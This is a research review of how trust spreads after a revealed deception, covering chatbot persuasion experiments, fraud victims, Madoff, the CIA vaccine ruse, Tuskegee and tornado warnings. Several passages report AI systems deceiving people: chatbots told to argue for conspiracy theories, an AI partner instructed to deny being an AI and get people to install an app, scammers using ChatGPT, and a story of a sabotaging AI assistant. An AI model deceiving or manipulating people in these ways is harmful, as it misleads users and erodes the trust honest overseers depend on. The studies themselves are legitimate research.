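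This shows that people who had just learned that an AI had misled them would still listen to another AI on the same subject. Someone who had come to distrust all chatbots would presumably have ignored the second one. However, participants gave no rating between the notice and the conversation, so the notice may have caused much of the effect.

A result from the fourth experiment also supports this. People whom a chatbot had argued out of a conspiracy theory had a corrective conversation that went back over what the first chatbot had said. Their belief in the theory stayed lower afterward, and the conclusion they kept was usually right.

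The researchers measured trust in AI before the correction and report only belief afterwards, so we don't know whether the 0.52-point gain in trust lasted once participants learned that the chatbot had been lying. After DISARM, one would expect the gain to shrink or reverse.

### Spillover from one AI system to others

AI systems can behave very differently under the same instructions. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were both told to argue for conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, while GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 points because it usually argued against them instead. People tend to judge AI systems by one another, which would badly mislead someone who had met only one of these two models.

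Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested this with a short story about an office assistant. In one version, the assistant installs malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues get into trouble. In the other, it installs ordinary software and nothing happens. Some participants read that the assistant was an AI and others that it was a person. They then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various bad things.

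In the first experiment, 720 participants answered questions about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about AIs or humans in general. The table shows ratings of the assistant's group.

| Group rated for likely wrongdoing (1–7) | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
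| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The reported standard errors imply that the first three rises are about 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a story about one office. The last could easily be due to chance. People therefore thought worse of AIs in general after one AI behaved badly, but a person's bad behavior hurt only their view of others in the same job. Manoli and colleagues suggest this is because people see AIs as similar to one another but know from experience how much humans vary. Even after the AI's sabotage, participants rated humans in general as more prone to wrongdoing than AIs.

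These participants read about sabotage rather than being lied to themselves, and they rated morality rather than trust. But the second row of the table should still worry overseers. Evaluators of AI systems are a small profession, more like personal assistants than like humanity as a whole, so one evaluator's misconduct could plausibly lower people's opinion of the others.

People also generalize from one algorithm's honest mistakes to other algorithms. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated the likelihood that a different algorithm in Kentucky would get such decisions wrong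 at 5.32 out of 7. The second group rated the likelihood that a different person there would get them wrong at 4.84.

Across the main experiments, this gap ranged from about 0.3 to 0.65 standard deviations. It was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology as among others, and in another sample, scoring well on a test of AI knowledge made no difference to it.

Learning that the systems were different did help. When participants read that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, they expected a new algorithm to fail about as often as a new person (4.64 against 4.45). This suggests that much of the spillover comes from a belief that the systems are alike, which accurate information can correct. A company whose chatbot has deceived nobody could try explaining how its chatbot differs from one that has, although a dishonest company could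 give the same explanation.

### Suspicion of human writers

Using AI can also make people seem less trustworthy, even when the AI has told no lies. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch, French and colleagues asked people to judge Airbnb hosts by their profiles, some of which AI had supposedly written. According to the summary in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), people trusted hosts about equally when all the profiles were labelled as AI-written or all as human-written, but when the labels were mixed, they trusted the hosts with AI labels less. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect. Perhaps people judge a host for using AI only when other hosts have taken the trouble to write their own profiles.

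The effect also applied to profiles that people only suspected were AI-written, which harms honest writers. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites six experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written profiles with 50% to 52% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 profiles, and readers suspected 52% of those and 48% of the rest, they would suspect 104 AI-written profiles and 384 human ones, so 79% of the people they distrusted would have written their own profiles. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) notes that readers often rely on wordiness or grammatical errors, which are misleading clues.

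Dibia mentions that people who use AI for writing every day can identify AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and point to what gave it away.

Book reviewers already make accusations of this kind. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that the reviewer suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them. The figure was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and no higher than 6% in any other category. Some reviewers had evidence, such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Nobody knows which of the books AI wrote, so the reviews can't show how many accusations were false, but a person who writes a dull book about generative AI clearly risks being falsely accused.

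Most readers of ordinary messages are far less suspicious. In experiments described in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, people who weren't told who wrote a message tended to assume it was a human, and those who often used AI themselves were no more sceptical. Levine's truth-default theory would predict this, since nothing had prompted them to wonder about the author. The Replicant Effect seems to occur only when a label, a warning or some oddity in the text triggers it. The title of *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* suggests that the effect may not apply to every kind of writing.

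Dibia cites 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. Someone who says nothing will usually avoid this loss of trust, so writers who use AI have a reason to hide it. As with the manipulative chatbot, trust falls after the disclosure, but here people lose trust in someone who was honest.

### From distrust of AI to distrust of people

The Replicant Effect does reduce trust in human hosts, but readers doubt a host because AI may have written the profile. A host who could prove that she wrote her own profile might lose no trust. This is a problem of authentication, like the hospital manager's problem with forged warnings.

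Institutions can lose trust by using AI. In one experiment by Longoni and colleagues, people read that an algorithm or a person at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, had mishandled most of the complaints it received. They then said how willing they would be to complain to their own state's consumer agency if it used the same kind of decision-maker. Those who had read about the algorithm were 0.52 standard deviations less willing. In another experiment, participants read about a failure in one police department's work to prevent child abuse. They rated their trust in a different department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person, a gap of 1.13 standard deviations.

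These are the most direct results on overseers, but they don't isolate the effect of the failure. Every group that judged the second police department had first read about a failure, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of police algorithms. No group read about an algorithm failing elsewhere and then judged a department that used no AI, so the results don't show whether distrust spreads to institutions unconnected to the failed technology.

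Keeping a person in charge may prevent much of the damage. People expected no more errors from a human official who made the final decision with an algorithm's help than from an official working alone (4.30 against 4.60). An evaluator that uses AI to test AI might benefit from stating who signs off on the results.

The evidence supports the idea that distrust spreads from one deceptive AI system to AI in general, and further to people and agencies that use AI or might have used it. It does not show distrust spreading to people who have no such connection. Manoli and colleagues came closest to testing this, because participants in their second experiment rated both AIs and humans, but the researchers used the ratings of the other group only to check their main result. Nobody has tested how trust in a company's safety team changes when the company's chatbot turns out to have lied.

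The debriefings offer a small hint about whether people who have been deceived still trust honest warnings. When the DISARM researchers admitted that they had told the chatbot to manipulate people, participants who had seen no disclosures believed them. These participants cut their rating of the advice's accuracy from 4.91 to 3.93 and raised their rating of its bias from 4.30 to 5.28. However, the researchers confessed at once, nobody contradicted them, and participants had nothing to lose by believing them.

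## Studies of fraud victims

The participants in these chatbot experiments lost only some time, whereas fraud victims have lost savings, and some have learned that their partner did not exist. Researchers have interviewed many victims, but usually about distress and money rather than trust, and mostly about frauds that people carried out without AI.

### What victims say they changed

Button, Lewis and Tapley report one of the larger studies in *A better deal for fraud victims*. In the summer of 2009 they held 30 interviews in person and had a research company telephone 745 people. The police and Barclays bank supplied most of the names for the telephone interviews. About 43% of the people telephoned had suffered identity fraud, and most of the others had put money into bogus shares or other investments. The interviewers asked people whether the fraud had changed their behaviour and let them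 name more than one change.

| Change | Share of 745 people |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| More cautious about investments and purchases in general | 22.0% |
| More careful about offers to invest, especially by phone | 14.9% |
| More careful with credit cards, especially online | 13.7% |
| A specific precaution, such as checking accounts regularly | 13.0% |
| Anger, loss of trust, fear of going out, addiction to scam mail and similar changes | 11.5% |

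Much of this looks like calibrated suspicion. Someone who stops listening to strangers selling shares by phone will miss few honest offers, because British rules ban most unsolicited calls about investments. A few people went further, including eleven who had stopped using a credit card and two who no longer answered their landline. At most 11.5% mentioned losing trust, because that figure also includes people who had become addicted to scam mail. The share who lost trust may be higher, since the question was about behaviour rather than trust.

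Whitty and Buchanan (2015), in *The Online dating romance scam*, interviewed 20 people who had been courted by someone using a false identity. Each interview lasted three to five hours. The police introduced some of the participants, and others volunteered after taking part in a survey. Sixteen had sent money, between £300 and £240,000. The other four had believed in the relationship but never paid.

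Some of the 20 victims said they had lost trust in other people and become less sociable. One woman, kidnapped by a Ghanaian man during the scam, was still afraid of all black men years later, so she distrusted many people who had done nothing to her. But most of the 20 kept using dating sites and avoided only the one where they had met the scammer. Two of them fell for another scam.

Victims also lost trust in themselves. Most blamed themselves for the scam, and one woman said she had "totally lost confidence". People who lose trust in themselves may still trust honest callers. Some people in the 2009 study had handed their cards or chequebook to a partner, which may be a good precaution if the partner is harder to fool.

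The interview study most relevant to overseers is *Understanding victims of financial crime* (2014), which Harvey, Kerr and colleagues wrote for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of financial firms in Britain. They interviewed 31 people whom fraudsters had approached about investments. Fourteen had lost £50,000 or more, and four had lost nothing. Afterwards, some checked every firm against the FCA's register, while others stopped investing. A few relied on signs that fraudsters can easily fake, such as well-printed brochures.

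Some of these victims had helped the FCA's investigators, and told the interviewers that they were now wary of strangers. The investigators had understood this and given them information that proved who they were, which the victims appreciated. Like the hospital manager who can identify the regulator's messages, these victims could accept an honest overseer once they knew it was genuine. However, every interviewee had either reported a fraud to the FCA or heard from its investigators, so the study probably missed victims who hung up on the FCA.

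### Trust before and after the crime

Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so unlike interviews after a fraud, they can show how trusting the victims were beforehand. They usually measure generalised trust, the belief that most people can be trusted.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust No More?*, used a nationally representative Chinese panel from 2012 to 2020. They found that fraud significantly reduced victims' generalised trust for up to two years, after which it tended to recover. This timing is approximate, and they recommend surveying people more often. There are also few comparable studies. Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, reviewed 21 studies of how fraud affects victims and describe only one as longitudinal, a Chinese survey of 21,803 people that appears to be Xia and colleagues' study.

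Panel studies of crime in general have found smaller effects on trust. *When does criminal victimization undermine generalized trust?* (2024) notes that earlier longitudinal studies found only small average effects. It analysed two panels, of 3,401 and 2,932 people in two German cities, and adjusted for people's earlier levels of trust. Violent crime and some kinds of repeated victimisation lowered trust more than other crime in the first panel, but not in the second. Fraud could be different because it works by exploiting trust, but these data don't show whether it is.

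Losing money may also lower trust even when nobody has lied. Jetter and Kristoffersen (2017), in *Financial Shocks and the Erosion of Interpersonal Trust*, used survey data on 22,112 Australians to track changes in each person's trust. Trust fell sharply after a financial blow such as bankruptcy, by about as much as after violence or property crime, but barely changed after a windfall such as a lottery win. Fraud victims might therefore trust people less partly because they lost money.

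Whitty and Buchanan's interviews suggest that losing money isn't the whole explanation, since people who had paid nothing described similar distress to those who had paid. But only four of the people interviewed had paid nothing, and being distressed isn't the same as becoming less trusting. A better test would compare victims whose bank refunded them with victims who lost the same amount for good.

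Even a perfect panel on generalised trust wouldn't show whether the teacher will believe her bank.

### Who becomes a victim, and who talks about it

If trusting people are easier to defraud, a survey that questions people only once, after the fraud, will understate how much trust the victims lost. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are trusting and 500 are wary, and fraudsters defraud 10% of the trusting and 5% of the wary. That makes 50 trusting victims and 25 wary ones, so 67% of the victims were trusting beforehand. If 20 of the trusting victims then lose their trust, 40% of all victims are still trusting, compared with 49% of everyone else. The survey would show a gap of 9 percentage points, although the share of victims who are trusting had fallen by 27 points.

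The bias could also exaggerate how much distrust fraud causes. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* points out that trusting people may be better at judging who deserves their trust. *Psychological and Functional Vulnerability Predicts Fraud Cases in Older Adults* (2016), which used four years of panel data, found that people who were already vulnerable were more likely to become new victims. If vulnerable people also tend to distrust others, researchers using a single survey would mistake that earlier distrust for an effect of fraud.

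A second distortion comes from who takes part. Button and colleagues warn that the vast majority of most kinds of fraud go unreported, so victims on police lists are already unusual. Low response rates narrow the group further. For the Police Foundation's *Health impact of fraud*, researchers tried to survey all 3,424 victims who had contact with two English police forces over 14 weeks, but only 311 (9.1%) completed the survey. The people hurt most by fraud may be the most eager to talk, or to get help that brings them to researchers' attention.

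Shame probably keeps other badly affected people away from interviews. Button and colleagues planned a discussion group in Birmingham, but all three victims who had agreed to come cancelled on the day. One of the two people at a London group thought the others had stayed away because they were "very ashamed". Interviews therefore can't show what proportion of victims stop trusting people. The next section covers records of what investors did after the Madoff fraud, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

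### Victims who fall for another fraud

Some fraud victims are deceived again, which suggests that being deceived does not reliably make people suspicious. In the 2009 study, 20.8% of victims had already experienced a similar fraud and another 12.1% a different kind. *Experiences of victims of fraud and cyber crime* found that around one in ten victims had suffered another fraud or cyber crime since contacting Action Fraud, Britain's national reporting service.

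These figures don't prove that victims learned nothing, because criminals often go back to people who have paid before. A victim who is half as likely as she used to be to accept a fraudulent offer, but receives three times as many, will lose money one and a half times as often.

Individual cases are more revealing. Many of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees went through what they call a second wave, in which the criminal tried a new story after the victim had discovered the scam. One criminal posed as the police and offered to return the money for a fee. Another admitted the fraud but said he had fallen in love with his victim during it. A woman called Vera in the study bought a webcam for a man who made this second claim, although the Serious Organised Crime Agency had told her to stop talking to him. She was furious with him and wanted her money back, but she also dreaded being alone.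 In a later interview, she believed that he loved her, and she was planning to send him more money.

Vera accepted an honest warning but didn't act on it. Two other victims said they would pay to continue a relationship they knew was fake. Distrust, whether calibrated or not, evidently protects people less when they badly want what the fraudster is offering. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, suggests that victims stay in a scam partly because of near-wins, much as gamblers keep playing after almost hitting the jackpot.

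Investment fraud victims were also open to new versions of the same story. One man in the FCA study, Kenneth, had bought shares through a broker that later claimed to be insolvent. When someone rang to say he was handling the insolvency, Kenneth contacted the FCA and then the American regulator, which told him that the caller's company was fraudulent. He cut off contact at once. But the call had made him think his shares might be worth something, and he went on to pay other companies in the same fraud at least £65,000 more. He had suspected only the company that the regulator named, not its partners.

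Fraudsters can exploit distrust. Harvey and colleagues found that victims who saw the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, as powerless or useless were particularly vulnerable to recovery fraud, in which a stranger offers to get lost money back. The caller might claim to represent a group of victims who are bringing a case against the original fraudsters. A regulator trying to reach a victim then has to compete with a caller who agrees with her low opinion of regulators. If she believes the caller and ignores the regulator, "indiscriminate distrust" is the wrong description, because she has become worse at telling honest sources from dishonest ones.

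### Blame and poor treatment

Some of this distrust comes from how organisations treat victims afterwards. Button and colleagues asked victims to rate the response they got from each organisation, and counted scores of at least 5 out of 7 as satisfied. Satisfaction was 75.5% for victims' own banks, 72.0% for the City of London Police, 43.0% for other police forces and 38.0% for the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor. Everyone in the study had experienced a fraud, so the fraud alone can't explain these differences.

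The figures may make the organisations at the top look better than they are, because the City of London Police and Barclays supplied nearly three-quarters of the names. But the interviews contain similar contrasts. Romance-scam victims whom British police had identified and approached described the officers as kind and understanding, while those who went to the police themselves mostly found them dismissive. In the FCA study, victims were generally positive if the authorities had investigated their case and less positive if not. One woman concluded that the FCA was "another useless government department" because, she said, its staff lost interest as soon as they heard that the firm was unregulated.

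None of these studies randomly assigned victims to good or bad treatment. The police may investigate the cases they are most likely to solve, which would give the victims in those cases more reason to be satisfied. Some people in the FCA study already thought poorly of the regulator before they contacted it. Still, many victims attribute their views to the treatment itself. In *Experiences of victims of fraud and cyber crime*, 25% of those who said they wouldn't report to Action Fraud again gave a previous bad experience as the reason. Police Professional's *Emotional toll on fraud victims worse than financial impact, research shows* describes interviews in which victims said reporting an online fraud had sometimes made them feel worse.

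The most extreme case in the 2009 study is a man the researchers call Harold. Several years after he fell victim to credit card fraud, detectives arrested him on suspicion of downloading child pornography. They dropped the matter about six months later, but neighbours gossiped and a friend moved her children away from him. Harold said he was no longer the open person he had been for 55 years, and he wouldn't tell the interviewer his real name. The fraud led to these events, but the police and his acquaintances caused much of the harm.

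Shame can keep victims away from honest people even after they learn those people were right. One romance-scam victim cut off a close friend who had challenged the relationship as a scam. When the victim found out that her friend was right, she was too embarrassed and ashamed to tell her. This made her unlikely to hear the friend's next warning, even though she now had good reason to believe it.

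### A week of messages from an AI partner

Romance-baiting is a newer scam in which criminals build a relationship with a victim over weeks or months, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. All 34 they asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and got back a reply to send. Many recent victims have therefore probably read affectionate messages written by AI without knowing it. When they discover the fraud, they may blame a person and never think about AI.

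The researchers also ran a week-long trial with 22 people, mostly from a university community. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, believing that both were human. One was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with added typing delays and small mistakes and instructions to deny being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

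Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). It was clearest for emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could have been chance. About 46% of participants (roughly ten people) installed the app the AI recommended, and 18% (roughly four) installed the one the human recommended. The comparison somewhat favours the AI. The human partners had only six hours of training and were chatting as part of their jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred the AI's app itself.

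Several participants had moments of doubt, but a simple excuse usually reassured them. One asked whether the partner was using AI and believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. This participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," after learning of the deception.

After the researchers said that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to participants reinterpreting, in hindsight, oddities they had excused at the time. The reveal also made the task much easier, since participants only had to choose the likelier of two partners. A true and specific warning may therefore help people use clues they already have. The researchers didn't test whether it would also make people suspect honest partners, which would have required giving the same warning to people who had chatted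 with two humans.

The participants also completed a standard questionnaire on how much they trusted people in general, which the researchers used as a baseline. They report no second measurement after the reveal, so the study doesn't show whether learning the truth about one partner affected trust in anyone else.

### Victims of cloned voices and deepfakes

No known study from 2025 or 2026 follows people who lost money to a cloned voice or a deepfake and measures whether they later believe honest warnings. None of the 21 studies that Bai and colleagues reviewed identifies voice cloning or deepfakes as the type of fraud.

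In the most closely related studies, researchers ask people about the threat. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports that most of the older people in the study had heard of such scams. Some couldn't believe that they would fall for a fake voice, while one said that AI made them "second guess things". Many already contacted a relative directly when a message seemed suspicious. This works without lowering trust in honest callers, but only if something about the call raises suspicion, and a good voice clone may not.

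In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, one participant knew older adults who had received fake emergency calls in AI-generated voices. The participant's family then agreed on code words, a routine check that doesn't depend on noticing anything suspicious. Another participant, who already couldn't use visual checks, worried that voice might no longer be a reliable way to identify people. Distrusting every voice would be especially harmful for someone in that position.

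Advice to potential victims often goes further than code words. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* recommends refusing calls and visits from strangers, including people who say they represent public institutions, and then consulting family or an institution. People who refuse all such contact will also turn away every real official, but those who then consult someone will find out that the official's warning was true.

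Banks could study how fraud victims behave without relying on the victims' memories, because they already contact customers about odd payments and know which customers have reported a fraud. A bank could compare how often each victim responded to its genuine warnings, or rang back to check them, before and after the fraud. It could then see whether this changed more for victims of cloned voices than for victims of human impostors.

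## What happens after an institution deceives or raises false alarms

Economists have used data on people's behaviour to study how three scandals affected trust. They compared people close to each scandal with people further away, before and after it became public. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change in the closer group is an effect of the news.

### Withdrawals from investment advisers after Madoff

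Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran an investment firm that used new clients' money to pay old clients' supposed profits. This Ponzi scheme collapsed in December 2008. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) studied how the fraud affected investors whom Madoff had not robbed. They combined the names and addresses of 10,276 victims, taken from court documents, with the official filings of 3,951 investment advisers. They left out Madoff's own firm and every adviser alleged to have invested with him.

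Roughly half of these advisers had offices in ZIP codes with an average of at least one victim. After the fraud came to light, they lost about 6.7% of the money they managed, relative to other advisers in the same state. Bank deposits rose by about 4% in ZIP codes with more victims. Advisers with clients in the most affected regions were also over 40% more likely to close, although only 2.8% of all advisers closed over two years.

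Gurun and colleagues estimate that investors withdrew $363 billion because of the fraud, while later estimates put the direct losses at no more than $17 billion. Most of the withdrawals must therefore have come from people who had lost nothing to Madoff. The $363 billion is less certain than the 6.7%, because to calculate it the researchers assumed that the link between victims and withdrawals holds even in states with hardly any victims.

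The obvious rival explanation is the financial crisis, which was at its worst in the same months. Florida, for example, had many Madoff victims and a severe housing crash. Madoff also chose his clients, who tended to be older, wealthier and Jewish, and they might have reacted differently to a crash regardless of the fraud. When the researchers matched advisers on their size and on the age, wealth and religion of the people around them, the estimated loss was slightly larger. Controlling for local house prices made little difference, and the two groups of advisers had shown similar trends before the fraud was revealed. An unmeasured difference between the communities could still explain some of the effect, but only if it began to matter just as the fraud came to light.

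The withdrawals had not reversed up to four years later. Fraud victims' trust in other people recovered sooner in the Chinese panel survey. The two results may be compatible, because someone who moves her savings to a bank in a panic may regain her trust in advisers but never get round to moving the money back.

Investors did distinguish between advisers. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in the number of victims per person reduced assets by about 8% at firms that advise private funds, which Madoff's firm resembled, and by 3% at other advisers. Offering financial planning, which involves regular personal contact, removed most of the effect.

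Investors seem to have relied on the wrong clues, even though their response looks like calibrated suspicion. An adviser can steal much more easily if he has custody of his clients' cash or securities, yet advisers with custody did not reliably lose more money than those without it. A friendly relationship protects clients much less than keeping their assets out of the adviser's custody. Madoff attracted many of his victims because he seemed to belong to their community.

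Some people also lost trust in authorities who had not deceived anyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulated Madoff's firm, had received evidence of the fraud three times, beginning in 2000, and had failed to stop it. In Gallup surveys, people more exposed to the fraud lost more confidence in the criminal justice system, though only if they had a college education or a higher income. People could reasonably blame the SEC for incompetence, and perhaps they extended that blame to the criminal justice system.

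### Vaccination in Pakistan after the CIA's ruse

While hunting Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA set up a fake vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected he was hiding. *The Guardian* revealed the ruse that July, two months after American forces killed him. The Pakistani Taliban had been attacking vaccination since the early 2000s, and now had a true story to use against it. They issued religious edicts accusing health workers of spying for the United States, and claimed that polio campaigns were an attempt to sterilise Muslim girls.

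Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (*In Vaccines We Trust?*, 2022) compared children born before and after the news in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. They expected parents in districts with more support to be more likely to believe the Taliban. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th. The data covered about 18,000 children under two, and a vaccine counted only if it appeared on the child's vaccination card, so the result doesn't depend on parents' memories or honesty.

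In a summary for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann add that parents became less likely to consult formal health workers when their children were ill. Distrust had apparently spread from vaccination to medicine in general. They also checked whether vaccines had become harder to get in the more Islamist districts, but the number of vaccination drives and the availability of health facilities had changed no differently there than elsewhere.

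The hardest problem is that the study can't separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda, because the districts where parents were most likely to lose trust over the ruse were also those where the Taliban had the most receptive audience. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann attribute the fall in vaccination to the combination. They also compare districts with one another, so their estimate would miss any reduction that the news caused equally across Pakistan.

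Vaccination fell more for girls than for boys, which helps to separate the two causes. A rumour about sterilising girls gives parents a reason to treat daughters differently from sons, while a story about spies does not. So some parents were probably acting on a false claim that the true story had made more believable. This resembles the liar's dividend, except that the Taliban could point to an actual deception rather than the mere possibility of one. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) warn that groups intent on spreading mistrust can magnify events like this one.

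Parents also had no easy way to tell a real vaccinator from a spy, so some of their caution is understandable. They faced the same problem as the hospital manager with her forged warnings, but had no signature to check. Nobody tested whether better identification of health workers would have brought parents back to vaccination. It might have reassured those who feared spies, but not those who believed that genuine vaccines sterilised girls.

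### The Tuskegee study and the dispute over its effects

The Tuskegee syphilis study is the best-known and most disputed example of a medical deception that destroyed trust. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service tracked hundreds of poor black men near Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the effects of untreated syphilis. According to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005), 399 of the men were in the late stages of the disease. Doctors told them they were being treated for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. By the time the study ended, 28 men had died directly of syphilis and 40 wives of men in the study had caught it. Jean Heller of the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

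Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the 1972 news about Tuskegee drove other black men away from doctors. They studied people aged 45 to 74, because younger people mostly see doctors for injuries and childbirth, when they have little choice. They combined three comparisons: black men with white men or black women, the years after 1972 with the years before, and places near Tuskegee with places further away. If the news mattered most to people who resembled the victims, older black men near Tuskegee should have reduced their doctor visits the most.

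With each standard deviation of closeness to Tuskegee, black men saw a doctor 1.29 fewer times a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer times relative to black women, falls of 20% to 30%. Their mortality rose by about 3.5% relative to white men and 7% relative to black women. Overall, the estimates imply that the news cut black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between black and white men in 1980.

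Several checks support this reading. Black men near Tuskegee were less likely to enter hospital but stayed longer when they did, as one would expect if they waited until they were seriously ill. The pattern was absent when the researchers compared white men with white women, or black women with white women. They also repeated the analysis centred on other places, and the effects for Tuskegee were larger than those for 92% to 98% of them. At the lower end of that range, though, about one in twelve places with no such scandal had an effect at least as large.

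The evidence on mistrust itself is weaker. In a 1998 survey, Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee trusted doctors less. But that was 26 years after the news broke in 1972, so the survey can't show whether mistrust rose then or had always been higher around Tuskegee.

Aaron Carroll, a doctor who writes about health research, raised other doubts in The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016). Alsan and Wanamaker had reported that the news affected black women's behaviour less than black men's, but Carroll found it hard to believe that the men would not have shared their fears with women. He added that a circle around Tuskegee takes in most of the Deep South, where black men's health could have worsened for many reasons, and that fewer visits might mean doctors were turning black men away. Alsan and Wanamaker had anticipated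 part of this by arguing that black Americans' access to care was improving at the time, and by showing that the results held within the South. But better access for black Americans in general doesn't rule out worse treatment of older black men.

Susan Reverby, a historian of the study, told Carroll that people often say "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism. If so, a patient who mentions Tuskegee may be thinking of how a doctor treated him last year. His distrust would then be partly warranted by his own experience, and the remedy would be better treatment rather than reassurance about a study that ended decades ago. Alsan and Wanamaker replied to Carroll that they had never put the whole blame on one event.

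The economist Robert Kaestner went further in 2024, concluding after he reanalysed the data for *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* that Alsan and Wanamaker had relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and had no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised black men's mortality. He accepted that the study could plausibly have created mistrust. Marginal Revolution's *Econ Journal Watch, new issue* (2024) mentions that the journal invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply.

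*Political Power and Mortality* (2025), a newer study of the US Voting Rights Act in the same region, gives another reason for caution. It found signs that mortality among non-white men over 50 rose by 3.1% in the areas the act covered, while the estimate for women was a decrease. The study compared counties with more and fewer migrants from Alabama and concluded that news of Tuskegee was unlikely to explain the rise. Older black men's health may therefore have diverged from black women's for a reason unrelated to Tuskegee, which would undermine one of Alsan and Wanamaker's main comparisons. The rise was only borderline significant, so it casts doubt on that comparison without refuting it.

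The 1.4-year figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a measure of the harm a revealed deception causes. The Madoff and Pakistan studies give better estimates, although they concern money and vaccinations rather than deaths.

### Tornado warnings and other honest mistakes

Weather forecasters often raise false alarms, but hardly anyone suspects them of lying, so their record shows how honest mistakes affect trust. In the United States, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado appears in the warned area during the warning.

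In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more recent false alarms. They analysed American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, adjusting for features of the storm and of the place it hit. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than expected and injured between 14% and 32% more. But casualty figures don't record who heard a warning and ignored it, and storms that are hard to forecast might also be more dangerous in ways the adjustments missed.

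An experiment avoids that problem. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated when it froze brought a much larger penalty. A computer program recommended when to salt, and the researchers varied how often it did so unnecessarily. Participants made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was either very high or very low. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

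It makes sense that slightly reducing false alarms has little effect. When one warning in four is right, sheltering is worthwhile if being caught unprotected would be more than four times as bad as the trouble of sheltering. If forecasters improved until one warning in three was right, the threshold would fall from four times to three. That difference should change few people's decisions about a tornado, since an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience compared with being killed.

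Stating a probability also changes what counts as a mistake. A forecaster who says "a tornado is coming" is wrong if none arrives. But if she says there is a 25% chance, she should expect no tornado three times out of four, so a listener who understood her has no reason to trust her less when none arrives.

Studies outside the laboratory disagree about how much false alarms discourage people from acting on later warnings. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes within two months in 1996, and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they left before the second storm. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and their county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether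 they took shelter. However, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

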